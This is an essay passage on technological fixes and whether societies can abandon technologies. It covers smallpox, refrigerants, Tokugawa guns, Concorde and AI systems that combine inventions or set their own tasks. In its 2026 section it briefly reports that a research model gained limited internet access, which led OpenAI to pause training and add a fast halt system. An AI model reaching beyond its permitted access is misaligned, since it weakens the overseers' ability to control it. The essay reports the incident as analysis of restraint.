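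Weeds adapt in much the same way, and fixes for them have been more profitable. From 1996 American farmers planted soybeans that survive the herbicide glyphosate, and sprayed so much of it that resistant weeds spread. Seed companies responded with crops that also tolerate dicamba, an older herbicide. Dicamba drifts, and in 2017 it damaged an estimated 3.6 million acres of other farmers' soybeans. Some of those farmers then bought the tolerant seed just to protect themselves from their neighbours' spray, which is a clear case of a technology creating demand through the harm it does.

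### Why smallpox vaccination could stop

There were still more than 10 million cases of smallpox a year in 1967, when the World Health Organization stepped up its campaign against the disease. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. The vaccine killed roughly one in a million first-time recipients, while the most common form of smallpox killed about three in ten people who caught it.

The campaign met the shrinking condition. Suppose each patient would infect five people if nobody were immune. If vaccination protects 85% of people, each patient infects only 0.75 people on average, and the outbreak dies out. In many places vaccinators didn't need such high coverage, because they traced and vaccinated each patient's contacts. Once cases reached zero, no infections remained to start another outbreak, and countries stopped routine vaccination.

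Smallpox was unusually well suited to eradication. The virus had no animal host, its rash made cases easy to find, and it didn't evolve a way around the vaccine. Smallpox is the only human disease people have eradicated, so it shows that a chain can end, but not that many do. Governments still stockpile vaccine because laboratories in the United States and Russia keep the virus. The vaccine also protected people against mpox, a related disease that has spread more easily since routine vaccination ended.

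### Sarewitz and Nelson's rules

In 2008 Daniel Sarewitz, who studies science policy, and the economist Richard Nelson proposed three rules for predicting when a fix will work. A summary from Sarewitz's university, *Experts detail the 3 rules for technological fixes* (2008), gives them as follows:

1. The technology must largely embody the link between cause and effect that solves the problem.
2. People must be able to judge its effects by fairly uncontroversial criteria.
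3. Research is most likely to help when it improves a standardized technical core that already exists.

They mainly contrast vaccination with teaching children to read. A vaccine contains most of what it takes to prevent a disease, so it works even in what they call a "notoriously dysfunctional" health system. Teaching depends on the teacher, the child and the school, and a century of research has not produced a dominant method.

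The smallpox vaccine satisfies all three rules, and so do antibiotics, at least for the individual patient: the drug kills the bacteria, the fever goes down, and chemists can modify a known molecule to make the next drug. The rules correctly predict that both would work, but not that the need for smallpox vaccine would end while the need for new antibiotics kept returning. Predicting that also requires asking whether the target can adapt. Bacteria, weeds and spammers can, and people who use AI to repair harm done by AI may face the same difficulty.

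The refrigerant substitutes met the first rule for ozone, because removing the chlorine removes the cause of the damage. They met the third because the compressor and coils stayed much the same. HFOs have trouble meeting the second. Scientists can measure ozone and agree on what counts as an improvement, but regulators have no agreed way to weigh a little TFA in the water for centuries against less warming now.

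In *A formal discussion of the Sarewitz-Nelson rules*, Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz argue that meeting the rules is neither necessary nor sufficient for a technology to advance. Volta's electric battery succeeded without a body of theory or a standard core. They recommend using the rules to screen out unpromising approaches. I think the rules can do little more than that, and someone else still has to check for side effects.

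### A fair test

Like Rosenberg's bottlenecks, these cases are famous because of how they turned out, so they can't show how often fixes create the next problem. Few people remember fixes that worked and caused no trouble, such as a guard on a factory saw that prevented injuries.

A fair test would start with a list of fixes drawn up before anyone knew their outcomes. One such list exists for refrigerants. Since 1994 the US Environmental Protection Agency has published decisions on which substitutes for ozone-depleting substances are acceptable. A researcher could check what harm each substitute on the first list did, including those that sold badly. A broader study could do the same for every safety and pollution device that governments required in a particular year.

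The researcher would have to compare each fix with what would probably have happened without it, and count growth in use as well as harm per machine. They would also have to check every case for side effects, including cases nobody had complained about. Johnston (2018), in *The Technological Fix as Social Cure-All*, warns that faith in fixes can discourage people from assessing their side effects. If so, the existing records will make fixes look safer than they are. The study would also have to run for a long time. Forty-six years passed between Midgley's proposal and Molina and Rowland's warning, so a researcher who checked on CFCs even after forty years would have counted them as a complete success.

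## Can a society give up a technology?

Manufacturers stopped putting CFCs in refrigerators, but people went on chilling their food with other gases. Whether that counts as giving up a technology depends on what giving up means. People can stop using a technology in three ways:

- *Replacement:* they drop it because they have something better, as most people did with the horse-drawn carriage.
- *A ban with a substitute:* a law or a strong social norm makes them switch to something that does much the same job, as with CFCs.
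- *Retreat:* they stop using it and go without what it did for them.

The stock of technology normally changes through replacement, so replacement fits all four readings. Banning a technology that has a substitute shows that people can redirect technology, but only giving one up without replacing it shows that they can do without it.

### Why going back is costly

Technology often works like a ratchet, a process that moves easily in one direction and is hard to reverse. One reason is that people have already paid for the things that go with it. Suppose a town could have had roads and cars for 600, plus 100 a year to run them, or trams for 500, plus 80 a year. The town built the roads, although trams were cheaper on both counts. Over the next 20 years, keeping the cars will cost 2,000, while switching to trams will cost 2,100 (500 to build the tramway and 1,600 to run it), so the town keeps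 its cars.

A population can also grow until it depends on a technology. Farmers spread more than 100 million tonnes of nitrogen a year in synthetic fertilizer. In 2008 Jan Willem Erisman and colleagues estimated in *Nature Geoscience* that this fertilizer fed 48% of the world's people, a share that would be about four billion today. Crops take up only about half of the nitrogen that farmers apply, so the world could manage with much less synthetic fertilizer, but it would still need some. Sri Lanka banned imports of synthetic fertilizer in the spring of 2021 and lifted the ban that November. The main rice harvest that followed was still more than a third smaller than the one before.

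The competitive pressure that Ellul described further disadvantages any firm or state that gives up a technology alone. An agreement between rivals can remove this disadvantage, but only if the parties can check on one another. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty against biological weapons but secretly expanded its programme.

Finally, people forget how they managed without the technology. The US Naval Academy dropped its course in navigating by the stars in the late 1990s, when satellite navigation seemed to make it pointless. It brought the subject back in 2015 because of worries that an enemy could attack the satellite system. Reviving the course was easy while some officers still knew the method, but it would have been much harder two generations later.

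### Guns in Tokugawa Japan

The best-known claim that a society deliberately gave up a technology comes from *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) by Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College. Perrin argued that the Japanese, who had made matchlock guns in large numbers since the 1540s, turned away from them after 1637 and went back to the sword for over 200 years. *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*, an essay based largely on Perrin's book, describes how the Tokugawa shogunate, Japan's military government, restricted guns. In 1607 the shogunate required gunsmiths to move to one town and get central approval for every order. For most of the eighteenth century it alternated between buying 35 large guns one year and 250 small ones the next. At that rate, it would have needed about 70 years to equip the 10,000 gunners who fought at the battle of Nagashino in 1575.

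Japanese historians reject Perrin's account, and *Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto, 2018) collects their evidence. In 1687 villagers in the Matsumoto domain owned more than 1,000 guns, while the domain's warriors owned 200. The 955 households on Shiiba mountain had 436 guns in 1745 and 586 by 1836. Villagers used them to hunt and to keep boar and deer off their crops. The shogunate's purchases also don't include guns that the domains made for themselves. According to MLIT, Japan's ministry of land and transport, the lord of Sendai secretly sent craftsmen to learn gunmaking and then ran a hidden gun works that produced weapons until the nineteenth century.

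The Japanese kept their guns but largely stopped shooting one another and improving the weapon. Enomoto reports an informal understanding that lords and villagers would not fire on each other. When villagers took guns to a protest, they fired them as signals. The matchlock remained Japan's main firearm for three centuries, while Western gunmakers moved on to newer designs.

Historians disagree about why gunmaking stagnated. Peter Lorge thinks peace made guns irrelevant, while Alexander Astroth credits the shogunate's controls. These causes are hard to separate, because the government that restricted gunmaking had also ended the civil wars and closed the country to most foreigners. On either account, the restraint lasted because Japan had no armed rival. By the mid-nineteenth century Japan did face one, and the shogunate urged the domains to make guns again, but the industry had declined.

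### Camels instead of carts

Between roughly the third and seventh centuries, people across much of the Near East and North Africa stopped using wheeled vehicles. In *The Camel and the Wheel* (1975), the historian Richard Bulliet explained that they switched to camels because camels were cheaper. Diocletian's price edict of 301 allowed 20 denarii a mile for a 1,200-pound wagon load and 8 denarii for a 600-pound camel load, so two camels could move the same weight for 20% less. Camels also needed no paved road, and one person could lead several of them.

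Roger Bagnall, who studies papyri from Roman Egypt, objected that donkeys did much of the carrying there and that wagons stayed in use for longer than Bulliet's account suggests. But if Bulliet is broadly right, the camel replaced the cart, and this looks like a retreat only to someone who assumes that a cart is always more advanced than a camel with a good saddle. Once the carts had gone, builders had no reason to leave room for them, and many cities developed streets too narrow for wheels. Such complements of the camel then made it harder to go back to the cart.

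### What Tasmanians lost

Rising seas cut Tasmania off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, argues that Tasmanians then gradually lost some of their most useful tools. At the Rocky Cape site, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, but only one for every 15 from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools then disappeared. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool, while Aboriginal people across the strait had hundreds more.

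Henrich's explanation is that a small group has trouble keeping a difficult skill. Everyone tries to copy the most skilled person, and most fall short, but a few do better. In a large group, somebody will probably surpass the old master and give the next generation a better model. The change in average skill per generation is

Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

where N is the number of people who learn from one another, α is how far a typical copy falls short, and β is how much the copies vary. Skill holds steady when N = e^(α/β − 0.577). For an easy skill with α/β = 5, that is about 83 people. For a harder one with α/β = 8, it is about 1,670. If the sea cut a network of 5,000 people down to 1,000, they would keep the easy skill and slowly lose the hard one.

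*Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (Vaesen, Collard and colleagues, 2016) objects that this depends on people copying the best performer. If children learn only from their parents, group size makes no difference. The paper adds that a group losing a skill could spend more time practising it. *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, a reply by Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, points out that the original model already allowed for learning from parents. As long as people sometimes copy the best performer, the threshold stays the same and skill just changes more slowly.

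Experiments on group size have given mixed results. Henrich and colleagues cite laboratory studies in which larger groups built up more skill. But *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* reports an experiment with paper planes in which flight distances improved when participants learned from one earlier maker, but not when they learned from two or four.

The archaeology is also uncertain. Fish bones vanish from Tasmanian sites about 3,800 years ago, which may mean that people stopped fishing, but one archaeologist has suggested that the earlier bones came from the stomachs of seals. According to a review cited in the paper-plane study, Tasmanian technology did not become simpler overall, because Tasmanians made more complex stone tools, clothes and canoes after they became isolated.

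If Henrich is right, Tasmanians did without technologies they had once had, and no collapse caused this. Like Byzantium's simpler army, that counts against Ellul's law of irreversible progress. But it is weak evidence about whether a society can *choose* to give up a technology, because nobody in Henrich's model decides to.

### Concorde

Supersonic passenger flight comes closer to being a technology that society chose to give up. Concorde flew from London to New York in about three and a half hours, but no airline has sold tickets for supersonic flights since October 2003. Ordinary jets are only a partial substitute, because they take about four hours longer.

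Some people blame regulation for the end of supersonic passenger travel. In 1973 the United States banned civil supersonic flight over land because of the noise, which limited Concorde mostly to ocean routes. Eli Dourado and Samuel Hammond argued in 2016 that the ban had stopped manufacturers from developing anything better. Others blame the aircraft, which carried about 100 people and burned several times as much fuel per passenger as a jumbo jet. Pan Am and TWA dropped their options to buy it in January 1973, before the ban took effect, although they may have expected it. I think cost was the larger cause, since no successor flew even the Atlantic route, which the ban did not affect.

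Supersonic passenger travel was easy to give up because so few people relied on Concorde. Airlines flew only 14 of the planes, and no city had grown up around supersonic travel. The loss may not be permanent. Air forces never stopped flying supersonic aircraft, so engineers kept the skills, and in June 2025 President Trump ordered regulators to lift the US ban on civilian supersonic flight over land.

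### Technologies that people resisted

The research group AI Impacts looks for what it calls resisted technological temptations. In AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, these are cases where somebody could expect to gain a lot from a technology but did not pursue it, because of harms that would fall on others. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives estimates for the three cases that its researchers have investigated:

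| Technology | Estimated value forgone | What people do instead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Use other sources of power |
| Vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives during the covid pandemic | Run slower trials |
| Geoengineering to cool the planet | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Cut emissions or put up with warming |

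Societies that restrict nuclear power or deliberate infection still have substitutes, though the substitutes are worse if these estimates are right. Geoengineering has no close substitute, but nobody had deployed it on a large scale. Refusing to start using a technology is much easier than giving it up later, because nobody has yet built anything around it or come to depend on it.

It is also unclear how tempting these technologies were. In AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, Rick Korzekwa explains that the people who decide whether to pursue a technology often can't collect the benefit. Faster trials might have saved many thousands of lives, but Pfizer and Moderna probably would not have earned much more. Korzekwa calls this the biggest reason to doubt that these cases show strong resistance.

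Nuclear power also shows how a move away from a technology can reinforce itself. At first, each doubling of capacity made plants cheaper by a constant fraction. From about 1970, regulation and public opposition raised costs and reduced the number of new plants. Builders therefore had fewer chances to learn how to build plants cheaply and safely, and the high costs gave people another reason not to order them.

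### The case that retreat is impossible

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), who founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, deny that such cases show much control. *The future of AI is already written* compares humanity to "a roaring stream flowing into a valley", which barriers can delay but not stop. As evidence, it cites simultaneous inventions and the irrigation, street grids and bureaucracies that the Aztecs and the Spanish developed separately. This view is close to reading 4, on which people cannot redirect or stop the process.

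Barnett and colleagues accept that countries can restrict nuclear power, because coal, gas and hydroelectric plants do the same job at a similar cost. They think the real test is a technology with a unique and overwhelming advantage, such as nuclear weapons, which many countries built and kept despite international efforts to stop them. Britain banned exports of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. American limits on strong encryption collapsed within five years in the 1990s. Barnett and colleagues treat human cloning as an apparent exception, but argue that it would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage, so one generation of restraint is weak evidence that societies can give it up.

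The point about substitutes is sound and fits most of the cases above, but it fits nuclear weapons less well. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them around 1990, and most countries that could build a bomb have not. The world's stock has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000. But South Africa gave up its bombs as the threats around it receded, and the states that still have them mostly face nuclear-armed rivals. The record suggests that states can give up a decisive weapon but rarely do while their rivals keep theirs.

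In *Technocalvinism*, Drago (2025) objects that nobody could refute the theory. If people give up a technology, the theory's defenders can say that its advantage was not decisive. This is a serious problem because Barnett and colleagues offer no way to measure an advantage in advance.

Drago also argues that governments and investors can steer technology. His example is renewable energy, where they funded solar and wind power while fossil fuels were still cheaper and kept the industry going until it could compete. This supports the view that people give things up more easily when they have a substitute, though it isn't an example of retreat. It also shows that people can create a substitute on purpose, so they may later be able to give up a technology that has no substitute today. Drago and the founders of Mechanize both have a commercial interest, since Drago runs an AI company and the Mechanize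 essay ends by inviting engineers to apply for jobs.

*Water Above the Ocean* accepts a good deal of technological determinism but replies that the route to an automated economy could matter as much as the route out of British rule did. On this view, the United States, Canada, Australia and India were all bound to leave British rule eventually, but they left in very different ways, and in India millions of people lost their homes. Barnett and colleagues concede that people can delay a technology, so inevitability alone gives no reason to hurry. Their case for hurrying relies on a separate claim, that automation will bring enormous benefits, and they spend little of their essay defending it.

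### Restraints on AI in 2026

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models on September 20, 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, and resumed on October 1. According to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. This temporary pause by one company shows that a leading developer can stop when it sees a danger, but 11 days is too short to show whether the company could keep the pause going while its competitors moved ahead.

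In early December *The New York Times* reported that the National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research* (December 2026). The companies had found weaknesses and told the government about them. Their joint statement of December 5 announced no pause, so on the public record they declined, though they did restrict access to the findings. In a December article, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued against slowing the work because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. This common argument from rivalry is stronger for codebreaking than for most uses of AI, because a rival could exploit a weakness that the system's owner had chosen not to look for.

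On November 3, voters in 10 states sided against data centers in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures, according to a CNBC count that Political Wire reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (November 2026). These local decisions limit where and how companies can build, but the voters can still use AI that runs on computers elsewhere, so they have given up very little of the technology itself. A company that loses one site can look for another, though companies would run short of sites if enough places voted the same way.

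The country's two largest school districts went further and restricted use. Education Week reported in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (September 2026) that New York City had announced a ban on generative AI for elementary and middle school students, and Los Angeles a moratorium for all students. Each policy applies to only one city's schools, and a moratorium is meant to be temporary. The schools can also return to teaching as they did before 2022, because most of their teachers remember how and few courses yet depend on AI. A district that tried this after designing lessons around AI for twenty years would have to rewrite its courses and retrain many of its staff.

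## Are people the combiners of technology or only its agents?

When people restrict a technology, they are deciding what to do with something that already exists. Some writers argue that people have less say in the inventing itself, and that they serve technology much as bees serve flowers. Whether this is true depends on which part of inventing they mean. Inventing involves three jobs:

- *Choosing the need:* someone decides which problem to work on.
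- *Making the combination:* someone puts parts, methods or natural effects together in a way that might solve it.
- *Judging and paying:* someone tests the result, decides whether it is worth having and pays for it.

Gary Starkweather did the first two jobs for the laser printer, and Xerox and its customers did most of the third. AI systems now make many combinations in fields where a computer can test the results quickly, and they do some of the testing. People still choose almost all the needs and decide what to pay for.

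### Bees and clover

Samuel Butler, an English writer, described people as technology's agents in *Darwin Among the Machines*, an 1863 letter to The Press of Christchurch, New Zealand. He treated machines as a new kingdom of life, in which usefulness to people had taken the place of natural selection. Machines still depended on people to reproduce, but Butler thought this might change, because people wanted machines that could make other machines.

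The letter is partly a joke. It ends by calling for the destruction of every machine, and adds that if this is impossible, people are already slaves.

Butler developed the idea in *The Machines*, a group of chapters in his novel *Erewhon* (1872). The chapters present a fictional treatise that answers the objection that machines have no reproductive system. It argues that red clover can't reproduce unless a bumblebee carries its pollen, yet nobody says that clover has no reproductive system. The bee is part of that system, and people may be part of the machines' reproductive system in the same way. The treatise also explains why people keep serving machines. Machines can't compete with one another, so people compete on their behalf, and anyone who fails to back the better machine falls behind. Ellul later made a similar argument about firms.

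The Canadian media theorist Marshall McLuhan used the same comparison a century later. In *Understanding Media* (1964), he calls people "the sex organs of the machine world" and says that machines repay them with wealth. Elsewhere in the book, he says that men have always had this role.

The comparison suits the third job better than Butler's treatise suggests. Bees visit clover for its nectar, so their appetites have influenced what clover is like. Similarly, manufacturers stop making machines that nobody wants. The treatise includes the objection that machines exist only because they serve human wants. Its reply is that servants can gradually become masters, since most people would now die without machines. But people can depend on machines in general and still choose between them, just as they depend on farming and still decide what to grow.

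The comparison of people to bees is a poor account of how technologies are combined. A bee moves pollen without trying to produce a new kind of clover, whereas Starkweather joined a laser to a copier because he wanted a printer. Bees also do nothing that corresponds to choosing a need.

Butler also gives the opposite view in the last chapter of *The Machines*, where another Erewhonian argues that machines are extra limbs. A spade lengthens the forearm, and a train is a foot that five hundred people can own at once. Both treatises describe the same dependence, and no observation could show which description is right. It is easier to find out who does each of the three jobs.

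### Blackmore's third replicator

The psychologist Susan Blackmore gives a more exact version of the agent view. A replicator is information that something copies. The first replicators were genes, and the second were *memes*, which are whatever people copy when they imitate one another. In *Temes*, Blackmore (2010) argues that a third is emerging, which is digital information that machines copy, vary and select. She calls people "stepping stones from one replicator to the next". She originally called the third kind "temes" but has since renamed them "tremes" on her web page *Tremes*.

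Roughly, varying information corresponds to making combinations, and selecting it corresponds to judging them. Choosing a need has no equivalent in Darwin's theory, because variation there doesn't aim at anything. But Blackmore described a similar role in her reply to a reader who had praised the internet for helping him connect ideas. She pointed out that he still wanted and chose the information himself, and wrote that the crucial step would come when artificial systems searched for their own purposes.

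In 2010 Blackmore thought people still did most of the varying and selecting. The Royal Society of Victoria's *Memes and Tremes* reports her later view that machines now do both without people, and mentions the software Amazon and Google use to choose advertisements. That software does decide which advertisement each person sees, but it learns from what people click on and buy, so human wants still largely determine which advertisements survive.

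Blackmore acknowledges a more basic difficulty with her theory. Peter Richerson and Robert Boyd, who study cultural evolution, deny that ideas and habits are replicators. If they are right, there may be no second replicator for a third to build on, though machines could still take over the varying and selecting.

### Why several people invent the same thing

The main evidence for the agent view is that different people often make the same invention independently. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of about 150 cases, including calculus and the telephone. In *Social Change* (1924), the psychologist Floyd Allport summarized Ogburn's theory that culture makes inventions inevitable by supplying inventors with the materials and concepts they need.

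In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, the sociologist Merton (1963) suggests that a discovery becomes almost inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough researchers are paying attention to the problem. Social needs or developments within the science may draw their attention to it. Merton adds that scholars have repeatedly rediscovered this idea too.

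Merton had made the bolder claim in 1961, quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples". He pointed out that others later repeated many discoveries that Henry Cavendish had left unpublished. Merton still thought genius mattered, because one genius did the work of a considerable number of less talented scientists, so progress would be slower without geniuses.

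Suppose 50 people work on a problem independently, and each has a 5% chance of solving it within ten years. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92.3%. It falls only to 91.9% if one of them gives up, but to zero if they all do. So success barely depends on any one person, but it does depend on people working on the problem. Merton likewise says that only individual men and women have ideas, not "the group".

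*Multiple Discovery* (2026) describes critics who object that the theory can't explain discoveries that only one person made. In the calculation, there is a 20% chance that exactly one of the 50 people succeeds, so some discoveries will have a single discoverer even if many people could have made them. But this also makes Merton's claim hard to refute, because both single and multiple discoveries fit it.

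The critics also say the theory neglects the education, focus and passion that creative people bring to their work. The calculation includes all of these in the 5% chance it assumes for each person. If nobody had the right training, each person's chance might be close to zero, and 50 people would do little better than one.

Simultaneous invention is mainly evidence about the combining of technologies. It happens when several people are already trying to meet the same need, so it can't show that technology determined which need they pursued. It also doesn't show who will pay for the result.

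### Lawrence's cyclotron

One of Arthur's own examples, the cyclotron, shows how much thought a combination can take, even though he says that technology builds itself as a coral reef does. A cyclotron accelerates charged particles along a spiral path. In 1929 the American physicist Ernest Lawrence read about an accelerator that Rolf Wideröe had built, in which an alternating voltage pushed particles forward as they crossed the gaps between metal tubes. To reach high energies, it would have needed a very long row of tubes. Lawrence knew that a magnetic field makes charged particles move in circles, so adding a magnet would let them cross the same gap repeatedly. With 1,000 volts across the gap, a proton that crossed it 80 times would gain as much energy as from a single push of 80,000 volts.

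For this to work, the voltage has to change direction in step with the particle. The time that a particle takes to complete a circle is

T = 2πm / (qB)

where m is its mass, q its charge and B the strength of the magnetic field. The particle's speed isn't in the formula, because a faster particle travels round a proportionately larger circle. The voltage can therefore alternate at a constant rate, at least until the particle approaches the speed of light.

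Arthur rightly uses the cyclotron as an example of an invention made from existing parts. But someone had to see that these parts belonged together and work out why the particles would stay in step with the alternating voltage. That person didn't have to be Lawrence, since the physicist Leo Szilard applied for a German patent on a similar machine in 1929. Szilard never built his, while Lawrence got a university and several foundations to pay for a series of cyclotrons. At least two people could find the combination, but it became a working technology only where somebody funded it.

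### Combining with AI

Arthur and Polak's simulation showed that a program can make useful combinations without any insight if it can test them quickly. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, also relies on quick tests, but it doesn't combine parts at random. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues explain in *AlphaEvolve* (2025) that a user supplies a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that scores proposed solutions. Language models suggest changes to the program, the evaluator scores the new versions, and the system bases further changes on the best ones.

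AlphaEvolve found a faster way to multiply two 4×4 grids of complex numbers, using 48 multiplications. The ordinary method takes 64. Volker Strassen's 1969 method, which multiplies 2×2 grids with 7 multiplications instead of 8, takes 49 when applied twice to handle the larger grids. Researchers also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems, and it matched the best known result in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%. It also found a better way to schedule work in Google's data centres, which recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources.

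People chose these problems and wrote the evaluators, but the system did most of the combining. The language models had learned from a great deal of human writing and code, so they depended on earlier human inventions, as human inventors do.

OpenAI used AI for combining on a larger scale. On October 6, 2026, it posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematics problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (October 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it solved or made progress on about 9% of them. Most of the problems were given in a single prompt, which left people little chance to help along the way. Finding a new proof often means combining known results in a new way, though a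 proof is a technology only in the broad sense, and only if somebody can use it as a method.

AI also makes each human combiner easier to replace. In the example of the 50 people, a company could add more attempts by running a model many times. It would gain less than the formula predicts, because the formula assumes the attempts are independent. Copies of one model have the same training and will often fail on the same problems, so 1,000 runs may add less than 1,000 people with different educations would.

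Evidence from ordinary companies shows AI helping people rather than replacing them as combiners of technology. *AI and Productivity*, a 2026 working paper by Acharya, Shao and Xu, studied 2,600 listed American companies and the 791,040 patents they applied for between 2011 and 2021 and later received. It used software installation records to date each company's first use of AI, then compared adopters with companies that had not yet adopted it. Adopters went on to file more patents, and other inventors cited these patents more often. The patents also drew on more distant fields, although a larger share built on the company's existing technology.

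Adopters also hired more inventors and formed larger teams with a broader range of skills. Acharya and colleagues take this as evidence that AI helped companies recombine knowledge. But adopters increased their research spending as well, so some of the additional patents may have come from the additional staff. Each inventor also became more productive, which suggests that staff numbers were not the whole explanation. To check whether adopters were simply better at inventing, the researchers used companies' earlier recruiting links with universities strong in AI to predict which ones would adopt it, and the results held up.

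Patent records can't show who did the combining, though. American law accepts only people as inventors, as a federal appeals court confirmed in 2022, so a patent would name people even if software had found the combination. The data also end before ChatGPT's release.

Acharya and colleagues describe an invention for which people chose the need, software did nearly all the searching, and both helped judge the results. Microsoft scientists wanted a new electrolyte, the material that carries charge inside a battery. AI models narrowed 32.6 million hypothetical materials to about 500,000, and then, with the help of physics simulations, to about 800 and finally about 150. AI filters and experts' criteria reduced these to 18, and the scientists made and tested the best candidate. The process took less than nine months, when it would normally take years.

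### Systems that set their own tasks

In Arthur and Polak's simulation, the circuits could never add a need to the list, but later programs can do something close to this. In *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer* (2019), Wang, Lehman and colleagues describe POET, a program that trained simulated two-legged walkers on obstacle courses it generated itself. It changed existing courses at random and kept a new one only if it was neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers. It also tried walkers from one course on others.

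One of POET's walkers learned to cross flat ground without fully standing up. POET then moved it to a course with stumps, where it had to stand to get over them. After POET moved it back to flat ground, the improved walker did better than the original. Training walkers directly on the hardest courses usually failed. POET could therefore generate intermediate needs that helped meet harder ones, but Wang and colleagues had decided that the walkers should walk and what kinds of obstacles they could face.

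*Absolute Zero* (Zhao and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to language models. It describes a model that writes its own programming exercises and then tries to solve them. Depending on the exercise, the model has to work out what a program will output, what input would produce a given output, or what program would turn a set of inputs into a set of outputs. A computer runs the code to check each answer.

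The model gets one reward for solving an exercise and another for setting a useful one. The second reward is 1 minus the share of attempts that succeed, or zero if none do. For example, the model gets 0.75 if two of eight attempts succeed and nothing if all eight do. This encourages it to set exercises that are hard but possible. After this training, the model did better on average at mathematics and coding than comparable models trained on tens of thousands of examples that people had selected.

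The exercises are needs only in a limited sense, because nobody wants the output of an arbitrary program. The model generates them because solving them is good practice, and Zhao and colleagues decided what the practice was for.

Systems can also choose smaller needs while doing useful work. An AI agent told to build an online shop may decide that it needs a database, just as Starkweather decided that he needed a fast-moving mirror. Many technical needs are of this kind, so machines are already taking over this part of the choosing, and agents will make more of these decisions as companies automate more of their AI research. But the agent looks for a database because somebody wants a shop. Neither POET nor Absolute Zero comes close to Blackmore's crucial step, in which a system would search for its own purposes.

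### Checking, judging and paying

Machines have taken over the most work from people where results are clearly right or wrong. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a mathematician or an AI writes a proof as code, and a small core program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the rules. A reader who trusts the kernel doesn't have to check the steps or trust whoever wrote them. The Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026) reports that about 45% of OpenAI's papers came with such code. OpenAI withdrew three of its manuscripts after a day because of a sign error, a kind of mistake that such checking is good at catching.

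The kernel checks the statement that somebody has written in code, which may not be the one they meant. For example, a program could correctly prove that every even prime greater than 2 is a perfect square, because there are no such primes. A person who overlooked this might think the result was a discovery. Somebody who understands the problem therefore has to compare the formal statement with the original question. AI can help with this too, but the intended meaning comes from the people who asked the question.

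Outside mathematics and software, testing is slower. A computer can predict how an electrolyte will behave, but scientists still have to make it. A new drug has to go through trials in which people take it and report how they feel. In these fields AI can suggest far more combinations than anyone can test.

Checking a result also doesn't show whether it is worth having, since a proof assistant accepts trivial theorems as well as important ones. Mathematicians decide which theorems matter by choosing what to read, teach and use. But reading all of OpenAI's manuscripts at one a week would take almost 14 years. Mathematicians will probably ask AI to suggest which ones to read, and the suggestions will influence what they think is important. If mathematicians always followed the suggestions, they would be close to Ellul's "recording device", though they could still ignore the AI or change what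 they asked it to look for.

Paying is the role that machines have taken over least. Software already buys advertising space and shares without a person approving each purchase, but it spends money belonging to people or their companies, within limits they set. Google pays for the computers that run AlphaEvolve because it wants cheaper data centres, and it can stop paying if the results are no longer worth the cost.

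## Does AI create needs that only AI can meet?

AI now produces code, papers and songs faster than people can check them, and the obvious way to check it all is with more AI. Ellul's claim that only technique can solve the problems technique causes was hard to test because he counted laws and schooling as technique. The claim that only AI can solve the problems AI causes is easier to test, because solutions such as rules, fees or extra staff are plainly not AI.

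Two questions decide each case:

1. Did AI create the need or enlarge it?
2. Has anything other than AI met it?

The claim holds in the strong sense only if AI created the need and nothing else has met it. If something else has, AI may still be the cheapest option, or just one of several.

### The argument from volume

Suppose a software team has 50 hours a week for reviewing code and receives 100 proposed changes, which allows 30 minutes for each. If AI doubles the number of changes and the hours stay fixed, each change gets 15 minutes. The team has to give something up, but it can choose what:

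| Response to 200 changes | Human hours needed | What it costs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spend 15 minutes on each | 50 | Less careful review |
| Review only half of them | 50 | 100 changes that nobody has read |
| Hire more reviewers | 100 | Twice the wages |
| Accept only 100 changes | 50 | The extra output |
| Let AI review half of them | 50 | Reliance on the AI's judgement |

Only the last response uses AI, so the arithmetic shows that the team must change something but not that it needs AI.

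AI review also saves less time if people have to check its comments. Suppose an AI reviewer cuts the time a person spends reading each change from 30 minutes to 12, but leaves five comments per change that each take a minute to consider. The 200 changes then need about 57 hours, so the team is still short of time. With two comments per change, they need about 47 hours. An AI reviewer that raises many false alarms can therefore be useless even if it misses nothing. For this reason, *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) studies the signal-to-noise ratio of AI reviewers as well as how many of the changes get accepted.

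### Code review

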